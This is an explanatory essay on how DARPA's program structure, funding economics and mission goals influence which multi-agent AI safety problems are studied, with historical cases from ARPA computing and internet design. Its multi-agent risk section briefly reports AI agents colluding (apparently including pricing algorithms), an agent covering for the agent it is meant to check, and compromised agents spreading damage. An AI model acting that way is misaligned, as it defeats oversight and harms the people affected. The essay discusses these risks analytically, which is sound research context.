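# How defense research program design shapes which AI safety problems get studied

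## What a defense research program is, and what multi-agent AI safety covers

Defense research agencies pay universities, companies and laboratories to work on technical problems that matter to the armed forces. The best known is the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), whose programs contributed to the internet, stealth aircraft and automated voice recognition. Its current subjects include groups of AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals and take actions with little supervision. For example, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)*, issued by DARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office in June 2026, invited proposals for large collections of agents that coordinate without a central controller.

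Multi-agent AI safety is the study of harms that agents can cause in groups but that no single agent would cause alone. If a military agency funds this study, the problems researchers work on depend on the program's design as well as its budget. A DARPA program has a stated mission, a manager with unusual powers, numerical targets and scheduled tests, and any of these can make one problem easier to fund than another.

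### The agency

US defense secretary Neil McElroy created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) by directive on 7 February 1958, four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Windham and Van Atta's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the agency, lists its first assignments as space, missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests. The agency added "Defense" to its name in 1972, becoming DARPA. It now describes its mission as creating and preventing "technological surprise" for national security. Officials writing in 2025 and 2026 call its parent department the Department of War, which MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, describes as the Trump administration's rebranding of the Department of Defense.

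DARPA's enacted budget for fiscal year 2026 was $4.322 billion, and the president requested $5.039 billion for 2027. That request is about a third of one percent of the $1,450 billion total in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). DARPA's share of early-stage research funding is much larger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), it held about a fifth of the department's science and technology budget in 2021 and had just over 200 government employees, about 100 of them program managers. DARPA runs no laboratories. In fiscal 2020, companies did 62% of the research it paid for, and universities did 18%.

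### From a manager's idea to a military user

A program begins with a program manager, who usually serves three to five years, conceives the program, picks the teams and can end their funding. J. C. R. Licklider, who led ARPA's computing research in the early 1960s, is the standard example of how much one program manager can do. The manager has to convince an office director and then the agency's director. DARPA uses eight questions for this, named after George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977. They cover what the program is trying to do, how people do it now, what is new in the approach, who cares, what the risks are, how much it will cost, how long it will take, and what the mid-term and final "exams" will be. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* describes answering them as the start of every program.

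Two of the eight questions seem especially important in choosing problems. To answer "Who cares?", the manager must name someone who would benefit, and in a defense agency the natural candidate is a military user. The question about exams favors problems that someone can test within a few years. It would be very hard to design such a test for a harm that appears only after thousands of separate organizations have let their agents interact for a decade.

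After approval, the manager writes a solicitation, a public document that states the program's goal, structure and measures and invites proposals. It often divides the work into technical areas, each with its own task. The teams that win funding are called performers, and managers commonly fund several at once to try different approaches. According to Windham and Van Atta, a typical program costs tens of millions of dollars over three to five years.

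The DICE solicitation lists five criteria for judging proposals, in descending order of importance: scientific and technical merit, the team's qualifications, contribution and relevance to DARPA's mission, plans for moving the technology into use, and realistic costs. Scientific and technical merit counts most, but even a team with a good idea has to explain how the result would strengthen US defense before the research starts.

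Performers then work through phases. Before the program starts, managers set milestones, which are results due by a certain date, and continued funding depends on progress towards them. Some programs also plan a down-select, when the manager drops some teams based on test results; DICE schedules one for month 23 of 36. The last step is what the agency calls transition, in which a military service or a company turns the proof of concept DARPA paid for into something people can use.

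In *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Cheney and Van Atta follow one program, the stealth aircraft Have Blue, through nearly all of these steps. In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official, described to Robert Moore of DARPA's tactical office a combat aircraft that radar would hardly detect. Program manager Ken Perko asked manufacturers for designs. Most of them offered slight improvements, and DARPA paid for a few preliminary studies. By the summer of 1975 only Lockheed and Northrop had credible concepts. Heilmeier then refused to go further without the Air Force's backing. That backing was doubtful because the Air Force saw little use for such an aircraft and was protecting its budget for the future F-16. Senior officials struck a deal that took no money from the F-16. Lockheed won the only contract for the next phase in 1976, test aircraft flew in 1977, and the Air Force took delivery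 of the first operational version, the F-117A, in 1981.

Heilmeier's condition gave the eventual user something close to a veto over the research before anyone knew whether the aircraft would fly. Have Blue was a secret program, and DARPA approached companies directly instead of publishing a call, so it is not a template for unclassified AI research. Cheney and Van Atta caution that their nine case studies are not a random sample, and several of the people they interviewed considered their own program atypical. Ideas came from the military in some cases and from researchers, agency directors or Congress in others.

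### Who chooses the question

The usual alternative is the peer-reviewed grant. A researcher proposes a question, other specialists judge the proposal, and the funder largely follows their ranking. The US National Science Foundation, the government's main civilian funder of basic science, works roughly like this. According to the Congressional Research Service, its program managers mostly inherit existing programs and must use review panels, whereas DARPA's managers may consult reviewers but don't have to. DARPA can therefore fund an unfashionable problem because one manager believes in it, or leave a problem that many researchers care about unfunded because no manager takes it up. The managers' independence is also limited, because current and former managers help recruit new ones, and critics worry that this keeps drawing on the same circle of people.

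Civilian funding for multi-agent AI safety falls somewhere between the two models. The Cooperative AI Foundation and four partners offer up to $1 million per project in *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for proposals due in August 2026. The funders wrote a research agenda, and applicants propose their own projects and milestones within it. One criterion, "philanthropic fit", is whether a failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes it unlikely that commercial interests will solve the problem. This is nearly the reverse of DARPA's transition criterion, which concerns who will take up the result.

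### Management, money and mission

DARPA combines three separate things that are easily confused. The first is a management style with strong temporary managers, fixed terms and milestones. The second is military funding. The third is a military mission, meaning that the research problem is described in terms of a military need.

Other organizations have adopted this management style. The US Department of Energy has ARPA-E, the intelligence agencies have IARPA, and Japan's ImPACT program drew on the same model. Civilian funders also use parts of it. Schmidt Sciences, a partner in the 2026 multi-agent call, pays in one-year installments that depend on progress. Military money has sometimes gone to aims that were only partly military. Around 1990, Congress and the administration had DARPA support industries such as semiconductors, largely to keep them competitive, and the later Technology Reinvestment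 Project paired defense developers with commercial firms and universities.

| Funding | ARPA-style management | Military money | Military mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have Blue (DARPA, 1970s) | yes | yes | yes |
| DARPA's support for industry, around 1990 | yes | yes | partly |
| ARPA-E | yes | no | no |
| National Science Foundation grants | no | no | no |

The mission can also narrow or broaden while the other two stay the same. DARPA does not have to meet the formal requirements that govern weapons purchases, so its managers can pursue research with no obvious use yet. Pressure from above still has some effect. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the defense department's chief technology officer, told senators that a year-old list of 14 priority technologies had shrunk to about six, according to the Department of War's *War Department's Science Enterprise Maintains Tight Focus on Half Dozen Key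 Areas*.

A program might leave out a safety problem for several reasons. There may have been no affordable test that could score work on it. If so, a civilian agency run like ARPA would probably leave it out too. Security rules may have kept away the people who would have raised it, or no military user may have needed it solved. These explanations call for different remedies, and you can rarely tell from the omission alone which one is right.

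### What multi-agent AI safety covers

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete overview of the field. It excludes risks that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, and sorts the remaining failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that want the same thing. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the US convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Those agents failed because they had learned different conventions, but agents can also fail because they are too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite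 shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents with identical prompts that had to choose between two services, A and B, after a success at A, without seeing one another's choices. They could have completed eight jobs by splitting up. If they had known the capacities and followed the random equilibrium strategy, in which each agent picks A with probability 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average. When all nine chose A, they did worse than they would have by choosing at random with well-tuned probabilities.

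In this vocabulary, conflict means any outcome among agents with partly different goals where at least one could have done better without making the others worse off. A trivial example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. A more serious one is a group of AI agents that fish a shared lake until the stock collapses. In a benchmark that included such a lake, a common pasture and industrial pollution, the best language models kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

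Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28% in places with two competing stations. Researchers inferred that the algorithms had learned to avoid undercutting each other. The evidence is strong but indirect, since nobody observed any agreement between the algorithms.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the problem lies in the agents' goals. Anyone who wants a useful team of agents therefore has a reason to work on miscoordination, whether or not they care about safety.

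Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows what another does not and may gain by hiding it, like the seller of a used car.
- Network effects: a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, alters how the whole network behaves.
- Selection pressures: training and competition favor agents with undesirable habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents keep reacting to each other's reactions, as when two pricing bots on Amazon bid a biology textbook up to $24 million in 2011.
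- Commitment and trust: agents cannot make believable promises and so miss deals that would help everyone, or they bind themselves to threats.
- Emergent agency: a combination of harmless systems acquires abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: attackers find new openings, and one compromised agent can spread the damage to others.

Hammond and colleagues stress that these categories overlap and may be incomplete. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the list and cites it as an inspiration for its 2026 funding call, so a comparison that uses the list as a yardstick is somewhat biased towards the civilian funders from the start.

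### One principal or many

A principal is the person or organization an agent acts for. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners observe that most groups of agents today serve a single principal, who organizes them as a team. Agents with different principals are only beginning to interact on shared digital infrastructure.

A single principal can give every agent the same goal, set common rules and replace an agent that misbehaves. The agents can still miscoordinate, break down or be attacked, and one kind of collusion remains possible, because an agent assigned to check another may cover for it. With many principals, obedience is not enough to prevent harm, since two agents that each serve their own principal faithfully can still deplete a shared resource such as a lake.

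An armed force has one chain of command. Researchers in a program built around its needs will therefore tend to assume that its agents all serve one principal. They will also tend to treat the other side's agents as attackers to defend against, and show little interest in how the two sides' agents might reach an agreement. Allied forces that pool their agents would be an exception, because each force still answers to its own government.

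## How program managers choose problems, and how far money moves researchers

The program manager who writes a solicitation decides whether its agents will all serve one principal. The effect of that decision depends on how freely program managers can choose problems and how readily researchers change topics in response. ARPA's history shows in some detail how freely its program managers have chosen problems. The evidence on researchers is mostly about physicists, biomedical scientists and small companies.

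### Licklider's office

In October 1962 ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run research on command and control, the systems through which commanders receive information and give orders. Licklider had already argued in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that people and computers should work through problems together, at conversational speed. Most computer users at the time handed over a stack of punched cards and came back hours later for the result. Licklider reasoned that generals and scientists both needed a machine that responded immediately, so he put much of his budget into time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at the same time.

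His office, which soon became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO), funded people and centers more than individual projects. It gave MIT a large award for Project MAC in 1963 and also funded groups at Carnegie Tech, Stanford and Berkeley. The head of a center could decide how to spend much of its money. AI research grew quickly at several of these places, although it had no definite military task.

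Licklider stayed less than two years. He recommended Ivan Sutherland as his successor, and the heads who followed shared many of his interests. One of them, Robert Taylor, started the computer network ARPANET.

Ruina's way of running the agency made this possible. Erica Fuchs writes in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* that he gave authority to office directors and program managers and valued scientific merit above immediate military use. He encouraged them to use money that did not expire at the end of the fiscal year, accept unsolicited proposals, award contracts without competition and commit funds several years ahead. Licklider could agree on a direction with someone he trusted and fund it for years. He also had the field almost to himself. Purdue University opened the first computer science department in the United States only in 1962.

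The drawback was that a university outside the circle had no open competition to enter, and a problem that interested none of Licklider's chosen people was unlikely to get money. The military mission was a fairly weak constraint, because Licklider interpreted it himself.

### Relevance, questions and competition

That latitude shrank during the Vietnam War. Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, wanted civilian agencies to take over research that had no military purpose. His amendment to the defense authorization for fiscal 1970 barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct and apparent link to a specific military function. A year later, Congress softened the wording to require only a potential link, as judged by the secretary of defense. Fuchs concludes that the amendment, though short-lived, had the lasting effect of shortening the time horizons of government research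 support, particularly in defense.

Some work changed funders instead of stopping. ARPA had funded a group of university materials laboratories since 1960, and the National Science Foundation took them over in 1972. A researcher could also keep the same project and describe it in more military terms, so a rise in military justifications after 1970 would be poor evidence that research had changed direction.

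After George Heilmeier became director of DARPA in 1975, he required every proposal to answer a set of questions. Fuchs lists six, while today's version has eight. Three asked about the limits of current practice, the state of the technology and what was new. The other three were about measurement: how to judge success, what the milestones and mid-term exams were, and how the director would know that the work was progressing. Fuchs's list lacks today's "Who cares?", but Heilmeier had little need for that question because he regarded DARPA as a mission agency that should directly support the defense department, and he went through every DARPA order looking for concrete deliverables.

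Licklider was back as head of IPTO when Heilmeier arrived. That spring he warned AI researchers in a message that the agency now preferred research tied to particular military problems, with a military buyer ready to take it over. His own method from the 1960s would have fared badly under Heilmeier's questions, because it is hard to say what the mid-term exam for a university center would be, or which milestone would show that a talented group is using its freedom well.

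The amendment and the questions excluded different research. A study of unexpected failures among groups of military machines would easily have met the amendment's requirement of a link to a military function. But it might well have failed the questions for lack of a milestone, since nobody can promise to discover new kinds of failure by a set date.

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 then removed much of the managers' freedom to pick a contractor directly by requiring open competition for most federal contracts. A research agency can comply by publishing a broad agency announcement, which describes an area of interest and invites anyone to propose, and then reviewing the proposals on scientific grounds. Congress relaxed the rules in 1989 by letting DARPA sign some agreements outside ordinary procurement law, but a manager who wants a particular kind of research still mostly has to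 get it through the wording of a public document.

### An old name on new solicitations

On 20 May, DARPA (2026) announced that its Information Innovation Office would again be called the Information Processing Techniques Office, the name of Licklider's office. The DICE solicitation on groups of AI agents, which Govly's *DARPA Solicitation for Decentralized AI Research (DICE Program)* (2026) lists as posted on 10 June, therefore carries that name. The announcement referred to the period when the agency studied the core principles of computing and communication, and Patrick Lincoln, the office's director, said the name reflected a focus on "first principles". The office also plans to analyze very large systems, such as supply chains and power grids, to anticipate risks to them.

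Officials also suggested on a DARPA podcast that broader office titles would free program managers to pursue a wider range of research, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026). They hope to work with more startups and with the non-defense parts of large companies. The article describes DARPA as adding faster deployment of AI to its traditional long-term research, a rather different emphasis from Licklider's.

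DARPA did not bring back the old contracting methods with the new name. *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), the office's general call for proposals, is a broad agency announcement under the federal acquisition rules. It replaced the previous office's call, which closed to new abstracts on 23 June. The office's interest in supply chains and power grids may matter more than its name. These systems have many owners with partly different aims, so a manager who took them seriously would have a reason to study agents that act for different principals.

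### How managers gather researchers around a theme

Fuchs's study, first published in 2010, gives an unusually close view of program managers at work in DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office from 1992 to 2008. She followed four technologies for making better chips: silicon-germanium and strained silicon, which DARPA funded in the 1990s, and three-dimensional packaging and integrated photonics, which it funded after 2001. Between 2006 and 2008 she interviewed about fifty managers, office directors, professors and people in industry. She compared their accounts with DARPA's archives and with the interviewees' publications and patents. She also spent three hours watching a team develop its technology in the hope of winning second-phase money.

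In the 1990s, DARPA program managers began by looking for a research direction. They learned what the military needed from senior officers stationed in DARPA's building and from visits to bases, and they also consulted scientists. One manager recalled that a conversation about carbon nanotubes led him to phone a Nobel-winning chemist, who arrived within two days. A Harvard chemist joined them. Fuchs found no joint papers, patents or other documented ties among the scientists at this meeting, so anyone studying the field through its publications would have missed the meeting.

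The manager then paid for early work by people who were already working in the same direction. Jason Woo of UCLA brought DARPA a graph with two data points, showing how a property of silicon-germanium changed with the share of germanium. The manager told him that "two dots don't make a program". Woo faxed over a third the next day, and DARPA sent him a small sum. The manager also called Bernard Meyerson at IBM, who was studying the same effect, and gave IBM about $2 million. Sometimes managers backed rivals. On one problem in chip manufacturing, the same manager paid IBM to work with thick films of silicon and Lincoln Laboratory to work with thin ones.

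Researchers who took the money had to present their results at workshops. There, Meyerson and Eugene Fitzgerald, founder of the company AmberWave, heard about each other's work. They worked on closely related materials but had never published or patented together. DARPA's support also reassured other funders. A manager said that it gave IBM the validation it needed to spend its own money, and a professor told Fuchs that National Science Foundation money usually came "in a second wave". DARPA did not intend to keep paying, and managers expected industry to sustain whatever worked.

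One official can therefore influence far more research than their own budget covers. But the managers Fuchs interviewed mostly chose among other people's ideas. One said he would not propose a program unless researchers already had ideas that might meet the challenge, and he wanted three or four. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting money, but it makes problems that nobody has started working on harder to fund, however serious they are.

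The George W. Bush administration appointed Tony Tether director of DARPA in 2001, and he changed the terms on which it funded research. DARPA's overall funding stayed roughly constant, but the share going to university researchers fell by nearly half. To keep their funding, researchers had to pass "go/no-go" reviews against fixed deliverables, typically after six to nine months. DARPA also classified more of its research and restricted foreign citizens' participation. Many solicitations required universities and startups to join teams with large established companies.

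A program on using light to carry data within a chip shows how this worked. Teams had nine months to demonstrate working devices, followed by a two-year phase with measurable milestones every six months. Established companies such as IBM, HP and Sun led every team except one from MIT. The manager said he had never told anyone whom to work with, but had structured the solicitation so that they would team up by themselves. He required every device to suit chip foundries' manufacturing processes because he did not want a record-breaking result that industry could not adopt.

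That requirement was reasonable for his purpose. It also ruled out research on devices that needed an unusual process, without anyone having to reject it explicitly. A solicitation for AI agents could have a similar effect if, for example, it required every team to use one set of simulated military tasks.

Fuchs concludes that the managers kept the same methods under Tether but brought together competing companies and their partners instead of leading academics. Some companies welcomed the chance to coordinate, but a professor who attended one of the workshops complained that the companies there were "all doing the same thing".

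She studied four technologies, all backed by DARPA, and had no comparison group of ideas that managers had turned down. She makes a good case that managers built communities and steered them. It is harder to know what the same researchers would have done with another funder's money, a question historians had been debating since the 1980s.

### Did military money redirect physics?

For about a decade after the Second World War, most federal money for physics at American universities came from the armed forces and from the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons. Paul Forman argued in *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987) that this money drew physicists towards techniques and devices their sponsors needed, such as atomic clocks, and away from a deeper understanding of nature, even though the physicists believed they were free to follow their interests.

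Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that physicists had kept their own aims and used military support to pursue them. He also objected to the idea of distortion, arguing that physics is what physicists do in the conditions of their time, so there was never an undistorted physics to compare with the Cold War kind.

The maser, a microwave amplifier that led to the laser, fits both accounts because Charles Townes was pursuing an interest of his own that the military happened to be willing to fund. He thought of the maser in 1951, while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on very short radio waves. The Navy wanted such waves for its equipment, and Townes wanted to study molecules with them. All three armed services supported his laboratory at Columbia University.

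Kevles is right that nobody has a standard for judging whether physics was "distorted", but a weaker version of Forman's claim doesn't need one. You can ask whether physics would have had a different mix of topics if, say, a civilian science foundation had paid for it, without assuming that mix would have been purer.

A field's focus can shift even when individual physicists keep their aims. Suppose that 30 of a field's 100 physicists work on devices, and a military funder doubles that number by paying for new posts and students. Device physicists now make up 60 of 130, so their share has risen from 30% to 46%, although nobody has changed topic or given up an ambition. In this case, Forman's claim about the field and Kevles's claim about individual physicists would both be right.

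The example also shows a gap in Forman's argument, because the other 70 physicists are still doing what they did before. To show that physics lost something because of military money, he would need evidence that there would otherwise have been more than 70, perhaps because some of the new students would have joined them. Neither historian had a comparison that could show this. Their dispute does show that a funder can change a field by persuading researchers to switch topics or by expanding the groups whose work already suits it. Economists have since estimated how much money it takes to get researchers to switch.

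### The price of a change of topic

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research in two main ways. In open competitions, scientists can propose almost anything within the agency's broad mission. In a request for applications, the NIH sets a topic and reserves money for it. Myers examined which scientists applied to these requests, how close each topic was to their earlier work, and how much money each request offered.

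He measured closeness with an algorithm that compares the text of a request with a scientist's past publications. Two texts score as more similar when they repeatedly mention the same topics, especially rare ones. The online appendix describes about 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a request, of which about five or six in every 10,000 led to an application.

A simple comparison would understate the pull of money, because scientists know that a large sum attracts competitors. Myers therefore predicted how many rivals each scientist would expect, and included that number in the model. In simplified form:

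chance of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money − d × expected rivals

The ratio of b to c shows how much extra money it takes to offset a move away from familiar work. In one version of the model in the appendix, Myers found that one standard deviation more similarity raised the chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000, while one standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. It therefore takes about 4.3 standard deviations of extra money to make up for the loss of one standard deviation of similarity. When he did not account for expected rivals, the effect of money fell to 2.4 in 10,000.

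The main result is that getting researchers to change topic by one standard deviation requires a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of the 2018 working paper, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as an extra $1 million a year and describes the change of direction as "qualitatively small".

Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Possible next projects include a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, a DNA vaccine against a relative of HIV, and a new method for tracking genetic changes in viruses. All of these stay within the same science. A standard deviation is the difference between an average next project and one that stays closer to the Zika work.

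If a fourfold increase adds $1 million, the virologist starts with about $333,000 a year and needs about $1.33 million to be equally happy with the less familiar project. These are expected values, so a 50% chance of $2.66 million would be equally attractive.

A four-year, $40 million program, which is an ordinary size for DARPA, has $10 million a year to spend. If its researchers had the same preferences, it could spend $1.33 million each to draw about seven laboratories to a slightly unfamiliar topic, or $333,000 each to support 30 laboratories whose work already fits. This crude calculation suggests why Fuchs's managers looked for people who were already close to a theme.

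Other presentations of the data show the same pattern. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), give an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that 10% more money changes similarity by about 1%.

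Some findings are more encouraging for a funder who wants a neglected problem studied. Scientists who won targeted grants significantly changed their research direction, and the change lasted. Targeted grants also produced at least as many publications as open ones, and Myers thinks the scientists they attracted may have been productive enough to more than repay the extra cost.

The estimate may overstate the cost of switching. NIH staff told Myers that they often wrote requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, so some of the topics may have been unpopular for reasons unrelated to distance. Part of the measured price could then be compensation for a dull or risky subject, which a funder of neglected problems would also have to pay.

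Getting researchers to change topics may also take less money in AI. Biomedical laboratories routinely buy single pieces of equipment that cost more than $100,000, while an AI researcher can often use the same computers and much of the same code for a new topic. Expertise and reputation are harder to transfer. Nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for AI researchers.

### Letting applicants choose

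A funder can avoid much of the switching cost by letting applicants name the topic. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Up Military Innovation*, studied a US Air Force program for small companies. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, sometimes in great detail, such as a durable, electrically conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

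Three evaluators scored each proposal, and a cutoff in the resulting ranking decided who won. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a later difference between them is probably due to the award. Howell and colleagues had data on 21,365 proposals and focused on 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not previously won an award from the program.

Winning an open award raised the chance of a later defense contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, compared with an average of roughly 17%. It also raised the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points and of a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, but they made companies more likely to win further awards from the same program. Howell and colleagues regard this as a sign that the program was supporting a closed group of regular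 contractors.

The most likely explanation is that companies knew of useful technologies that the Air Force had not thought to ask for. Part of the explanation could also be that open competitions attracted better companies, since the applicants were younger and less likely to have held defense contracts. But open awards also helped companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions, and conventional awards increased patenting when the topic was less specific.

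These results do not show that open calls are better for safety research. The measures of success were contracts, investment and patents, and the open program worked partly because companies could adapt products they were already developing for private customers. Work to prevent a harm that spreads across many organizations may have no customers. If DARPA let companies propose any work on groups of AI agents, they might well choose coordination and reliability, which buyers want anyway, over bargaining failures between different principals. Specifying the topic could then be the only way to get the neglected problem studied, though Myers's estimate suggests it would be expensive.

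### More research, or different research

Extra defense spending also affects how much companies spend on R&D. Using data on industries in OECD countries and on French companies, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen estimated in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019) that a 10% rise in government-funded R&D led to about 4.3% more privately funded R&D. Employment in R&D rose as well, so the money did not simply raise researchers' wages. Governments may support an industry because it is already doing well, which would make their support look more effective than it is. The economists therefore relied on changes in defense R&D, which often follow from wars and politics rather than an industry's prospects.

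These figures measure the amount of research, so the estimate would be the same whether an industry's total rose because companies took up the military's problems or because they did more of what they were already doing. Howell and colleagues compared two ways of choosing topics, but the outcomes they measured don't show what the companies would otherwise have worked on. Only Myers measured changes in the direction of researchers' work. None of the three studies concerns AI safety. Myers's scientists were applying for health grants, without security restrictions or a program manager who could suggest a collaborator.

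## Mission goals and what they left out: computer networking

DARPA's 2026 programs on AI agents cite the internet as a precedent. The internet is also a good case for studying how a military mission affects research, because several of its designers have described their goals and what they neglected.

### Surviving an attack and sharing computers

The popular story of the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, merges three projects with different goals. In that story, the US military built the network so that its communications would survive a nuclear attack. WTOP's *ARPANET reshaped secure communications for the modern military era* (2026), produced in partnership with the military shipbuilder HII, is a recent example.

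The nuclear part comes from Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the Air Force. In 1964 Baran proposed a national network with many redundant links and no center, so that messages could get around whatever an attack had destroyed. According to Keyed In's *Edges and Ends* (2022), a newsletter that summarizes work by the historians Bradley Fidler and Quinn DuPont, Baran also wanted to encrypt every message so that a spy could not tell which ones were valuable.

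The ARPANET connected its first four sites in 1969. ARPA was paying for expensive computers around the country and wanted researchers at one site to be able to use the machines at another. The historian Janet Abbate told the American Historical Association that ARPA created the network "not for direct military use" but to connect civilian researchers at different universities.

In *An Interview with Vinton Cerf* (O'Neill, 1990), Cerf, who worked on the ARPANET as a graduate student and later helped design the internet, attributed the ARPANET's technical design to cost. AT&T suggested a direct line between every pair of computers, which would have required 435 lines for thirty sites. ARPA instead chose packet switching, which cuts data into small blocks so that many users can share the same lines. As a student, Cerf had never heard of Baran's work, although the two had studied under the same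 adviser. According to *Keyed In*, some of the project's military backers knew Baran's design and promoted it, but the civilians who built the network left out its encryption because it added complexity and they did not need it.

DARPA's own history, *ARPANET* (2020), is closer to the popular version. It includes secure communications among the original goals and presents packet switching as a way to keep one failed node from bringing down the whole network. Engineers had good reason to worry about failed nodes, but the security goal is harder to believe because the core protocols had no encryption.

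Military aims mattered much more in the third project, the internet itself. In 1973 Robert Kahn of ARPA asked how a computer on a mobile radio network could communicate with one on the ARPANET. The armed forces wanted to link vehicles, ships and aircraft, which telephone lines could not connect. In a 1977 demonstration, data from a vehicle on a California freeway traveled by radio to the ARPANET, by satellite to Europe and back to a computer in Los Angeles. Another exercise, with the Strategic Air Command, used airborne radios to reconnect pieces of the network after a simulated nuclear attack. Surviving an attack therefore did become a goal of the internet, about ten years after Baran's proposal and in a different project.

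### The use nobody had asked for

Users soon found another purpose for the ARPANET in sending email. *Email Bibliographic Timeline* (2022) dates the first demonstration of email between networked computers to the fall of 1971. By 1973 email made up three-quarters of the network's traffic, according to *Digital Media Sharing and Everyday Life*. It also repeats a remark from Abbate's research by Les Earnest, a Stanford computer scientist, that he and others had expected people mainly to log in to distant computers and transfer files. *History of Computer Communications* notes that email was in none of the original specifications, although Larry Roberts, who ran the project at ARPA, thought it would be important. Cerf remembered Roberts writing one of the first usable programs for reading it.

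*Inventing the Internet*, Abbate's 1999 history, concludes that user-driven development runs through the internet's whole history, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's description of the book. This limits how much a mission statement can determine. Email spread without its own research program because the network would carry any kind of data, and a programmer could write the software without asking for money or changing the network. Features that required changes to the network itself could not have spread this way, so the designers' priorities mattered more for them.

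### The ranked goals

David Clark of MIT joined the internet project in the mid-1970s and took charge of the architecture of its main protocols, TCP and IP, in 1981. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, gave the overall aim as making effective shared use of existing networks. He then listed seven further goals in order of importance:

1. Communication continues when networks or gateways fail. (Gateways, now called routers, pass data from one network to another.)
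2. The internet supports several types of service.
3. It works with many kinds of network.
4. Different organizations can manage their own parts.
5. It is cost effective.
6. Connecting a computer takes little effort.
7. It is possible to account for the use of resources.

Clark attributed this order of goals to the military setting. In a war, getting hold of whatever equipment still works matters more than recording who used it. He wrote that a mainly commercial design would clearly reverse the positions of survival and accounting, and that a different order would have produced an entirely different network.

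The list is Clark's reconstruction, which he called "one view" of the objectives. Some features he derived from the goals were missing from the first published design, by Cerf and Kahn in 1974, so hindsight may explain part of the neat fit between goals and design. But Cerf and Kahn had discussed accounting in that paper as an important function, and fourteen years later the internet still had few tools for it. The designers had known about the problem all along but worked on other things first.

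### Keeping track of a conversation

When computer A sends a file to computer B through several gateways, something has to record how many packets A has sent, which of them B has acknowledged and how much more B is ready to receive. Engineers call this information state. If a gateway holds the state and then fails, A and B lose track of the transfer, even if another route is available. The network could keep copies in several gateways, but three copies protect against only two failures, and keeping copies consistent is difficult.

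The designers kept the state in A and B instead. It is then lost only if one of those two computers fails, in which case the conversation is over anyway. Clark called this "fate-sharing". Gateways could handle each packet, or datagram, separately and keep no record of it after passing it on. After a failure, they could send the remaining packets by another route without first recovering any records.

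The drawback was that the network relied on every computer attached to it to number, acknowledge and resend its packets properly. The designers accepted this because early experiments used only a few versions of the software, which they could control. As the internet grew, badly written software on one computer sometimes harmed the network as well as that computer. In notes added to the paper in 2013, Clark wrote that without state in the network, there are few ways to restrain a computer that misbehaves.

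Because gateways keep no record of conversations, they also make it hard to account for network use. A telephone company can charge for a call because each call has a caller, a recipient, a beginning and an end. A gateway handles separate packets and has no direct way of telling which ones belong together. It can count them, which is enough to charge a customer by volume but not much else. Tracing packets to their source is also hard, because the sending computer writes its own source address on each packet and the gateway has no record of the conversation to check it against.

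Clark had an idea for a network that could both survive failures and keep good accounts, which suggests that the order of the goals did make a difference. Gateways would recognize a "flow", a sequence of packets from one source to one destination, and keep some information about it. The end computers would renew this information regularly, so a gateway could lose it in a crash without lasting damage. Clark called this information "soft state", and by 1988 DARPA was exploring alternatives to the datagram along these lines. The proposal doesn't seem to have needed any recent invention. It probably came fifteen years into the project because accounting was at the bottom of the list of goals and civilian customers had only recently begun to press for it.

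### The congestion collapse of 1986

Congestion was not on the list, even though ARPA's researchers had studied it from the start. At UCLA, Cerf flooded the early ARPANET with traffic to see when it would switch to another route. A single line carried about 40 kilobits of useful data per second, and he recalled getting perhaps 70 by using two routes. Kahn predicted that the network would fail under certain conditions, and others doubted him until he and Cerf made it fail.

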